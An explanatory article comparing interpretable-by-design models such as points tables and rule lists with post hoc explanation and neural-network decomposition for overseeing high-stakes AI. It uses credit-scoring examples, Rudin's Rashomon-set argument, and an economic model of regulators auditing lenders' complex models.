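# Interpretable-by-design models or post hoc decomposition for the oversight of high-stakes AI

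## What the two approaches are

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in lending, medicine and criminal justice often need to know how a model arrived at its output. One broad approach is to build an interpretable-by-design model, whose form developers restrict before training so that people can follow how it computes its output. The other is to train a model that people cannot follow and analyze it afterwards. Some of these analyses produce post hoc explanations, which are summaries or second models that describe why the first model gave its outputs. Another kind, post hoc decomposition, splits the internal workings of a trained neural network into parts that people can interpret. The same choice arises for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

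### One refusal, two models

Suppose a homeowner applies to a bank for a line of credit, and the bank scores the application with the table below. The table comes from *FasterRisk* (2022), which describes an algorithm that learns such tables from records of past borrowers. The records came from the US credit-scoring company FICO. An inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit file. The external risk estimate is a score from outside the bank, and a higher score means lower risk.

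| Condition | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Date of latest inquiry missing | −4 | 0 |
| Latest inquiry less than a month ago, or date missing | 2 | 2 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | 2 | 2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or below | 3 | 3 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or below | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 10 |

Ten points correspond to an 86.8% risk of default, so the bank refuses the application. The applicant can redo the sum by hand and see what would have changed the score. With 13 satisfactory accounts, the score would have been 8 points and the risk 75.5%. With an external estimate of 80, the score would have been 4 points and the risk 40.7%.

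The bank could instead use a large ensemble of decision trees. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) trained several such models on the same FICO data, where "default" means falling more than 90 days behind within 24 months. One had 10,000 trees. Each tree puts the applicant through a short series of tests and returns a number, and the model adds up the numbers. Nobody can keep that many trees in mind, so Bücker and colleagues explained a single decision with a bar chart of each input variable's contribution to the prediction.

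A refused applicant might learn much the same thing from the points table as from the bars, for instance that a low external risk estimate counted heavily. The two can differ in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is not in question for the points, because they are the calculation that led to the refusal. The bars come from a separate calculation, and their lengths can depend on the order in which the method processes the variables.

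### Models that people can read

Points tables are one of several kinds of readable model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that there is no universal consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but there is general agreement that people can understand rules, scores, regressions and decision trees when they have few parameters.

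A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found the list in data, though it looks like a rule of thumb.

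A scoring system assigns small whole numbers of points, as the bank's table does. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one that doctors can use to screen for sleep apnoea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 at 40, and loses 6 for being female. Any total above 1 is a positive screen. A 62-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 therefore scores 2 and screens positive; without the hypertension she would score −2. A scoring system that also converts points to probabilities is called a risk score.

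Additive models allow more detail. A generalized additive model has one curve for each input variable, and its output is the sum of the heights of those curves at a person's values. In a diabetes model, a doctor can see from the blood glucose curve where the risk starts to climb. Scoring systems are a special case in which each curve has a few steps with whole-number heights. Developers can also add terms for pairs of variables, but they seldom add more than a few.

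### Opacity, complexity and secrecy

Boosted trees are the usual opaque alternative for tabular data. The training algorithm grows small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors the earlier ones left. Because a tree can test several variables in sequence, the effect of a person's debt can depend on their age and account history, and this dependence can differ from tree to tree. Vidal and Ferry describe boosted trees and random forests, which average many trees, as the dominant choice for strong performance on complex prediction tasks. For images, sound and text, developers mostly use neural networks.

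How opaque a model is depends on how many quantities a person must consider together to trace one output, not on how many parts the model has. Rudin puts the human limit at between five and nine. If each tree in a boosted model tests only one input variable, the trees add up to one curve per variable, however many trees there are, and anyone can plot those curves. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) makes a similar point about model types, that a large regression may not be explainable while a sparse neural network could be.

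Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if a company keeps it proprietary. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because nobody outside its maker knows the formula. A court order could make the formula public, but disclosure would not make a model of 10,000 trees readable. Anyone can download the weights of some large language models, but *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, reports that it remains hard to assess how those models will behave. Even the bank's points table is not entirely open, because six of the applicant's ten points come from the external risk estimate, and the table does not show how that estimate was calculated.

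### Inside a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets the weights. The number a neuron passes on is called its activation, and it varies with the input.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so they are harder to interpret than monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one. Researchers therefore look for features, which are concepts that the network represents internally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "mentions a dog". A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons.

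In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions (a layer has as many dimensions as neurons). For example, a layer of two neurons might represent "dog" by activity in the first neuron alone, "French" by activity in the second alone, and "legal text" by activity in both. These patterns overlap, so anyone who reads the first neuron to check for dogs will also pick up legal texts. Shi and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as the concepts seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but left open how much carries over to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, though one of the field's core hypotheses.

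Researchers use post hoc decomposition to try to undo this overlap. Their best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. Other methods split the weights instead. If the bank scored applicants with a neural network, a chart of reasons would relate the facts on the application to the result, while decomposition would look for concepts the network had formed in between, perhaps "recent financial trouble". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders only approximate the activations, so faithfulness is an issue for decomposition as well.

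Interpretability by design also extends beyond small tables to neural networks. Barez and colleagues review several ways to train a network so that it is easier to interpret. One is to train a weight-sparse model, in which nearly all connection weights are zero (an ordinary network is called dense). According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the motive is that standard training optimizes for prediction without tying the predictions to variables that could explain them.

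### Measuring how well a model predicts

Two measures recur in comparisons of risk models. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In lending, the positive cases are the defaults. Suppose the points table gives risks of 75.5% and 40.7% to two people who go on to default, and 50.0%, 24.4% and 13.2% to three who repay. The defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, all except the pair with 40.7% and 50.0%, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

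Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. The table gives applicants with 5 points a 50% risk, so about 50 out of 100 such people should default. The AUC does not measure calibration. If the bank halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the bank would expect 25 defaults among those 100 people and get 50. About half the people in the FICO data defaulted, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes them as an especially difficult group to lend to, so a bank that used the table on ordinary borrowers might rank them well and still overstate the risk for nearly everyone.

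A high AUC can also mislead, because it depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues mention an example from fertility treatment in which many obvious cases in the test sample had inflated the reported AUC.

### Who needs to understand the model

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) argues that designers must ask who should be able to understand a system. In the report's example of a car's check-engine light, a mechanic wants to know that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver only needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic.

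The refused applicant's position is similar to the driver's, except that the applicant may want to contest the decision. They need to know the true reasons in their own case and, if possible, what would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that telling laypeople that 15% less debt would have secured the mortgage may help them more than technical detail.

The operator, here a credit officer, has to decide whether to follow the score. To do so, the officer needs to know which variables drove it and what the model leaves out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but many may not know this.

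A validator checks the model before the bank uses it and at intervals afterwards. The reasons for a single decision are of limited use to validators, who need to know how the model behaves across all applicants and whether its assumptions hold. A regulator needs enough of the same information to judge whether the bank complies with the rules, sometimes for a model built by an outside vendor who is reluctant to explain it. One short points table can serve all of these people. With a boosted ensemble, the bank has to prepare separate explanations of single decisions and of overall behaviour, and somebody has to check each of them.

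The standard terms are little help in specifying any of this because sources define them differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk management framework from January 2023, reverses these definitions, as the FSI paper notes in a footnote. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines interpretability as insight into the data and explainability as insight into the model. A boosted ensemble with a chart of reasons could therefore pass as "explainable" in the FSI's sense, but to meet NIST's definition the bank would have to describe the mechanism. It is safer for a rule to state what developers must do, and whether they must do it before or after training.

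### Where the views part

Some people would require interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Others would permit complex models under audit, or would rely mainly on tested performance. Part of their disagreement is about values, but much of it comes down to four questions of fact:

1. Do readable models predict less accurately than opaque ones, and if so, on what kinds of data?
2. Do post hoc explanations match what the model actually computes?
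3. Can researchers decompose a large network after training, completely enough for someone to rely on the result?
4. Could developers build frontier models without superposition?

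## The case for requiring interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the case for requiring readable models in the 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper that contains the three-rule arrest list. Her case covers high-stakes decisions and the troubleshooting of models. Rudin argues that developers who train a black box and explain it afterwards often gain no accuracy, and that they take on problems a readable model does not have.

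### Objections to explained black boxes

Many developers accept an opaque model because they expect it to predict better. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. Once analysts have prepared such data well, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex models, such as neural networks and boosted trees, and much simpler ones. She criticizes a 2016 chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and it isn't based on data.

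Rudin's main experience of this comes from New York City, where her team predicted failures in the underground power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the records and reprocessing the data. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that the power engineers could read the simple models and helped correct both the models and the data. This is a single project with very messy records, some from the 1880s. It is stronger evidence that readable models help people repair data than that they match black boxes on clean data.

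Rudin's next objection is that an explanation cannot match a black box completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell which group they are in. Even an explanation that matched every output could rely on different features from the model. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a second model could use race to reproduce most of a risk tool's predictions even if the tool does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

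This argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true of a black box without replacing it. For example, a bank can rerun its model on a rejected application with $5,000 less debt and check whether the model approves the loan. Rudin replies that several different changes might reverse a refusal, and that the bank does not know which would be easiest for the applicant. That makes the statement less useful, but it is still faithful to the model.

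An explanation can be correct but leave out how a model reached its output. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Rudin shows that the maps for two labels on the same photograph of a dog, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the image mattered but not how the network used it.

Judges and doctors often know facts about a case that are not in the database. If the score comes from a points table, they can see whether it already covers such a fact and how many points similar facts carry. They have to guess how far to adjust an opaque score, as judges do with COMPAS.

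If a black box comes with an explanation model, people have to debug both. Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. This is an argument for small models, since a long readable questionnaire would have the same problem.

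### How an algorithm finds a readable model

Rudin's short rule lists come from an optimization. The algorithm searches for the list that minimizes

error rate + λ × number of rules

where the error rate is the share of training cases that the list misclassifies. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which is the amount of training error they would accept to make the list one rule shorter. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth keeping. Suppose that the best possible lists of three, four and five rules perform as follows:

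| Rules | Error rate | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.03 | 0.380 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.04 | 0.384 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.05 | 0.378 |

The five-rule list scores best, but an algorithm that added one rule at a time would have stopped at three, because no fourth rule improves accuracy enough to offset its penalty. Step-by-step methods such as CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, can also produce models that are too long. Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

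CORELS, the algorithm that produced the arrest list, finds the best possible list. A set of theorems lets it rule out huge numbers of candidates at once, so it doesn't have to examine each one. On the Florida arrest data it finished in under a minute. The algorithm for scoring systems minimizes a similar sum, except that every point value must be a whole number between −10 and 10. Analysts can instead round the coefficients of an ordinary regression, but the result tends to be less accurate.

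These searches have since become much faster. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that algorithms can find accurate, sparse decision trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. They can also list every good sparse tree for a given dataset.

The formula does contain a trade-off, since any λ above zero can reduce accuracy on the training data. Accuracy on new cases would suffer only if the discarded rules reflected a real pattern rather than an accident of the sample.

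### The Rashomon set

Rudin's reason for expecting the cost to be small is that a dataset often supports many good models. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best. If the best model misclassifies 30% of cases and the margin is five percentage points, the set contains every model that misclassifies up to 35%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class of models F as

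all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

where L is the loss (a measure of error) on the training data, f̂ is the best model in the class and θ is the margin.

The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO (then called Fair Isaac), gave an example in his reply to Breiman. All his models with 27 to 36 input variables had performed equally well on the test sample.

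If many models are good, some of them are probably simple. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99^526, or half a percent. Semenova and colleagues use this case for intuition but call it artificial, because people don't choose simple models at random.

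Their main theorem relies on two conditions instead of chance. For every good complex model, there must be a simple model that makes nearly the same predictions. The loss must also be smooth, so that models with nearly the same predictions have nearly the same loss. Under these conditions, a large set must contain simple models, and a larger set contains more of them.

Noise would explain why large sets of about equally good models are common. A problem is noisy if the inputs do not settle the outcome, as when two borrowers have identical files but one repays and the other defaults. In Rudin's account, noise makes the measured loss more variable, so complex models do worse on test data. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class turns out to be about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured this share for decision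 trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and it fell as the models grew more complex. To rely on the result, an analyst only has to suspect some noise, not know how much there is.

### Where the inference can fail

Even a large Rashomon set may contain no readable models if the readable models are all in one part of the larger class and the good models are elsewhere. The same can happen when the loss is not smooth. For example, if the loss counts right and wrong decisions, moving a predicted risk from 51% to 49% can turn a correct decision into an error. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

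Semenova and colleagues looked for indirect evidence for the theory in 38 public datasets. For each, they estimated what share of all decision trees seven levels deep were good, and they compared five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees. Wherever the share was large, all five performed similarly, including the simple ones. A large share here means about one tree in 10^39, because almost all possible trees are useless. The researchers call these correlations evidence for the theory but not proof. When the share was small, the algorithms sometimes performed alike and sometimes very differently, and the theory does not cover that case.

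Semenova and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points and treated differences of up to about 5% between algorithms as similar performance. A readable model could therefore be almost five points worse than the best black box and still count as equally good, but many lenders or hospitals would care about a much smaller gap. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, says only that a large Rashomon effect correlates with simple, accurate models, yet it concludes that black boxes have no performance advantage. That conclusion would require direct comparisons on real decisions.

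Some problems have very little noise. If a photograph contains a chair, the right label is always "chair". Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on such problems, and that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She still favors readable models there, and her 2019 paper describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network her colleagues built it from. People can follow the comparisons, but the network still learns its own measure of similarity.

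A readable model may also lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many weak signals. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) presents a method for giving plain-language explanations of predictions made from tables, and warns about data in which hundreds of weakly informative input variables interact. There may be no concise description of such a pattern, so a model that doesn't have to be readable may predict better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects to Rudin's position more broadly, arguing that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems.

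Part of this disagreement is about what "simple" means. Rudin includes additive models and optimized decision trees, or roughly anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because he compared complex models only with linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending has to rise or fall steadily with age, while in an additive model it can fall and then level off. A broader definition makes it easier for a simple model to match a black box's accuracy, but it gives people more to follow.

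### The costs that Rudin concedes

Readable models take more computation to build. Limits such as a small number of rules or whole-number points make the optimization problem very hard in the worst case, whereas explanation methods usually rely on derivatives, which are easier to work with. Readable models also need someone who knows the field to decide what would be readable there and construct meaningful input variables, and Rudin admits that many organizations have no analysts who can do this. If the data are clean and complete, training a black box is much easier. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, extra analysis costs less than a flawed model.

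Rudin regards profit as the more serious obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers switched to a short public rule list. She sees no clear way to make money from the three-rule arrest list, even though it was about as accurate as COMPAS in her comparison. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who agrees that nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

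Vendors also have little reason to simplify their models, because individual errors do not hurt them. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a form, while the company that designed the form loses nothing. Rudin sees policy as the only solution to the profit problem and proposes two mandates. She also suggests that funders could pay developers a lump sum for a readable model and then release it to the public. She grants that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

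### Recent statements and language models

Rudin still holds this position. In Gulan's interview with her, *Opening the Black Box*, she says there is no evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in high-stakes settings, and that readable models have done as well as black boxes or better in every application she has studied, including mammography. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her April keynote speech, is slightly more cautious. Her team found that a black box that predicted breast cancer years ahead relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed "nearly as well".

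In the same speech, Rudin proposed that algorithms should return all sufficiently good models instead of one, so that users can choose. Her proposal follows from another consequence of the Rashomon effect that she described to Scallan, which is that an input variable may be important in one good model and unimportant in another. Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes only the model that the developer happened to pick, and may mislead anyone who wants to know what drives the outcome in general. A readable model has the same limitation. The bank's points table is one of many that fit the data about equally well, and a different table might have accepted the refused applicant. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but the applicant may see the choice as arbitrary.

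Rudin's argument does not yet extend to large language models. In the Gulan interview, she calls language the toughest frontier and says researchers have no definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT. She compares these systems to a smoothie, in which nobody can tell where any ingredient went. In 2021, she and her colleagues had already listed disentangling neural networks as one of ten open challenges.

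Rudin classes language as non-noisy, but language models learn to predict the next word, which is a noisy problem because the preceding words seldom determine it. Still, nobody can predict the next word well with a points table, so the distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems does not explain the difficulty. Besides noise, Rudin's theory requires a class of readable models that performs nearly as well as complex ones, and language modeling lacks one. Developers who want readable language models look for that class among neural networks, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which cites both Rudin's 2019 paper and the work on Rashomon sets.

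## The case for permitting complex models under audit

Rudin's proposal has little downside if readable models predict about as well as black boxes. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2024), the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford and Scott Nelson of the University of Chicago ask what a regulator should do if readable models predict worse. They conclude that the regulator should usually allow the complex model and constrain it through a short description of its behaviour. They prove this in a formal model and then test it on US credit records.

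### A regulator, a lender and three policies

Economists study delegation with principal-agent models, in which a principal relies on an agent who can do something the principal cannot but who has different aims. Here the principal is a financial regulator and the agent is a lender that builds a credit score. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of default. The regulator wants accuracy too, but it may also want smaller differences between racial groups or predictions that stay accurate in a recession.

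The regulator cannot fully examine a model with hundreds of input variables, either because the model is too complicated or because the lender keeps it secret. The regulator sees only a simple description of the model, which Blattner and colleagues assume is a linear regression. An auditor runs the lender's model on a set of applicants, then fits a regression that approximates the model's predictions from a few chosen variables. One coefficient might show how much higher the predicted risk is, on average, for people with a past default. The method of choosing the variables and fitting the regression is called an explainer.

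The regulator has three options. It can allow only simple models, which it can see in full and whose every coefficient it can dictate, but their predictions are cruder. It can allow complex models without constraining them, so that the lender uses all the data for its own ends. Or it can allow any complex model, provided that the regression that describes it has the coefficients the regulator specifies. The regulator then controls the part of the score that the regression captures, and the lender decides the rest.

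This setup already allows for Rudin's objection that an explanation cannot match a black box completely. The coefficients accurately describe the model's predictions for those applicants, but they leave out much of what the model does. The important question is how much harm the lender can do in the part they leave out.

### When a simplicity rule is best

Under either kind of regulation, the final predictions differ somewhat from the ones the regulator would ideally choose. With a simple model, the shortfall is whatever the simple model cannot capture of the regulator's ideal. With an audited complex model, it is whatever the audit cannot capture of the disagreement between the two sides. Blattner and colleagues prove that the audited model is better for the regulator if and only if

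unexplained part of (L − R) < unexplained part of R

where L is the lender's preferred prediction for each applicant and R is the regulator's. The unexplained part is the mean squared error that remains after the best linear regression on the permitted variables. A simplicity rule is best when the inequality runs the other way. That usually takes a severe disagreement, or an ideal model so plain that a simple one can nearly reproduce it.

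The theorem is therefore consistent with Rudin's argument. If she is right that simple models lose almost nothing on tabular data, the right-hand side is close to zero, and even a modest disagreement that escapes the audit justifies her rule.

This invented example has four equally common kinds of applicant. The regulator wants the score to reflect the risk of default in a recession, when people who have borrowed against their homes may be in trouble. The lender gives more weight to normal times. The table shows the default risk that the regulator and two versions of the lender would assign to each kind of applicant.

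| Applicant | Regulator | Lender, mild disagreement | Lender, severe disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default, no home credit line | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| No past default, home credit line | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| Past default, no home credit line | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Past default, home credit line | 40% | 36% | 24% |

Suppose the simple model can use only one variable, past default, and the audit looks at the same variable. The regulator's best simple model gives 15% to everyone without a past default and 35% to everyone with one. It misses the regulator's ideal by 5 percentage points for every applicant, so the mean squared error is 25.

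In the audit, the regulator requires the predictions to average 15% and 35% in those two groups. The mildly misaligned lender's predictions average 13% and 33%, so it adds 2 points to every prediction. Each prediction is then 2 points above or below the regulator's ideal, and the error is 4. The severely misaligned lender's predictions average 7% and 27%, so it adds 8 points to every prediction, which leaves an error of 64. The audited complex model has a lower error than the simple one for the first lender but a higher error for the second.

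Complex models need no audit in one kind of conflict between buyer and vendor. A hospital may buy a model from a vendor that trained it on different patients, while both agree on how likely each kind of patient is to have the disease. A flexible model can be right about each kind of patient separately, whereas a simple model has to compromise between them, and the vendor will favour its own sample. This assumes that the vendor has enough data on the kinds of patient the hospital treats.

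### Choosing what to audit

The audit failed in the severe case because it looked at past default, a variable the two sides already agree about. Past default is the natural choice for summarizing the lender's model, since it moves the predictions by 20 points and a home credit line moves them by only 6. Blattner and colleagues call this kind of description agnostic. It uses the variables that account for as much as possible of the model's average behaviour, which is also the aim of many standard explanation tools.

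A targeted explainer uses the variables that best predict the disagreement. In the example, the regulator would require average predictions of 20% for people without a home credit line and 30% for people with one. The severely misaligned lender's average for the second group is 14%, so it has to add 16 points to each prediction in that group. Every applicant's predicted risk then matches what the regulator wanted.

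| Policy | Error, mild disagreement | Error, severe disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 25 | 25 |
| Complex model, unregulated | 8 | 128 |
| Complex model, audit of past default | 4 | 64 |
| Complex model, audit of home credit lines | 0 | 0 |

The last row reaches zero only because the invented disagreement depends on a single variable. With real data, some disagreement would remain, but the targeted explainer is still the best choice in the formal model. If the regulator is concerned about a racial gap, the targeted variables are those that best predict an applicant's race, even if they are weak predictors of default.

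*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives a simpler example. A lender can choose a risky lending policy, a conservative one, or an imprecise one that neither it nor the regulator wants. The risky and conservative policies may be alike in most respects, so a general description could distinguish both from the imprecise policy but not from each other. The regulator would then not be able to tell whether the lender had chosen the risky policy or the conservative one, which is the only choice they disagree on.

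### The credit-bureau study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80% of the sample and tested them on the rest. The outcome was a default of any severity within 24 months, and there were 518 input variables. The complex model used boosted trees. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and each audit also covered five.

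In the first test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. The files did not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They assumed the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
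| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

A model that assigned everyone the average chance of repayment would have an error of about 0.130. Under the targeted audit, the complex model lost about a quarter of its advantage over that baseline, which is more than the "small cost" that Blattner and colleagues describe. The lender's simple model lost nearly half.

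In Blattner and colleagues' results, the regulator's simple model reduced the approval gap by about 3.5 percentage points, leaving a gap of 1.0 points. Their introduction instead gives 1.0 points as the reduction, which does not match these results. The simple models substantially narrowed the gap, and their main weakness was accuracy.

The regulator's simple model had a slightly smaller gap in average predictions than the complex model with the targeted audit, and the regulator's objective in the study penalizes this gap, not the gap in approvals. The audited model does better overall because it is more accurate. The targeted explainer's advantage over the general one was also modest on this measure, at 0.6 points, and most of the improvement came from having any audit.

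The targeted explainer selected noticeably different variables from the general one. The general explainer concentrated on records of missed payments, while the targeted one included average credit limits and whether people had been paying off their cards in full, which may reflect unequal access to credit in the past.

In the second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession, while the lender gave recessions a weight of 20%. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none would otherwise. In the recession, the unregulated complex model had an error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's simple model. With an audit, the error fell to 0.156 under either explainer. The choice of explainer made little difference because both picked variables about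 past credit trouble. The test shows that a complex model can hurt a regulator who does not audit it, but the conflict between regulator and lender comes from an assumption about how people behave in a recession, not from recession data.

### How simple the simple model was

A linear regression on five variables is a weak baseline. Blattner and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to all 518 variables. Its AUC was 0.860, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees, and its mean squared error was 0.0959. About 85% of the difference in error between the lender's simple model and the boosted trees therefore came from limiting the simple model to five variables, and the rest came from its linear form.

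Both five-variable models also did clearly worse than a logistic regression whose only input was a commercial credit score. That regression had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted audit. The credit score is not itself readable, so it could not serve as the simple model here, but a simple model with a higher error is a poor guide to what careful analysts could build.

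Nobody could follow a regression with 518 variables either, so these figures do not show whether a readable model would have matched the boosted trees. Blattner and colleagues did not try an additive model or an optimized points table. An automatic procedure picked the five variables, whereas Rudin expects experts to construct meaningful ones. Lending studies that directly compare modern readable models with black boxes are better evidence on accuracy.

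A few more variables may not be enough. Blattner and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten and twenty variables and found the same pattern, though the simple model was still linear. In slides on an earlier version of the work, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) compared a neural network on 50 variables (AUC 0.842) with a logistic regression on 20 (AUC 0.797). However, the logistic regression that the regulator preferred had a smaller racial gap than the network under a targeted audit (0.33 against 0.46, measured in log odds). A regulator that cared strongly about the gap could reasonably have chosen the simpler model.

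If a readable model could reach an error of about 0.103 with a similar racial gap, the audited model would have no advantage in the first test. The formal argument would still hold, but the inequality would no longer support using the complex model.

### What the regulator has to know

A targeted audit works only if the regulator knows what to target. A regulator that looks for racial gaps may miss a lender that takes on too much recession risk, and vice versa. The regulator also has to decide what the coefficients should be. In the formal model, the regulator knows everything except the lender's model, including how the data are distributed. In the credit study, the researchers trained the regulator's ideal model themselves, using boosted trees on the same data, and took the required coefficients from it. Few regulators have a lender's data and the staff to do this for every model they oversee.

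Gillis and colleagues accept that audits are less useful if the regulator cannot observe the training data and has little idea what the data will show. They argue that this strengthens the case for simple models, as do severe misalignment and a small loss from simplicity. They suggest that people who fear an existential risk from AI often believe some combination of these three conditions holds. For large language models, the loss from simplicity is plainly not small, so a regulator that wanted to ban complex ones would have to justify the ban by the other two conditions.

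Regulators could look for the misalignment first, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose starting with error rates, broken down by type of error and by social group. If a lender wrongly refused many good borrowers from one group and few from another, it would have to justify the pattern. If it could not, the regulator could demand more information about the model. Publishing error rates reveals no trade secrets and does not help applicants game the score. But a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its rate of wrongful refusals is hard to measure.

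Cofone and Strandburg also question how much of the regulator's ignorance is unavoidable. They argue that companies may cite trade secrets or the risk of gaming to hide self-serving choices. Blattner and colleagues treat the limit on what the regulator can see as fixed, whatever its cause. If the limit is partly the lender's choice, the regulator can also try to loosen it, and a fuller description of the model would leave the lender less room for self-serving choices.

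The regulator could also stress-test the model by running it on selected applicants before the lender deploys it. Unlike a regression, which describes how the model treats a few variables across all applicants, a stress test shows everything the model does with the applicants selected. Gillis and colleagues think this may be easier to carry out and better suited to disagreements about particular kinds of cases.

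### From a diagnosis to a better model

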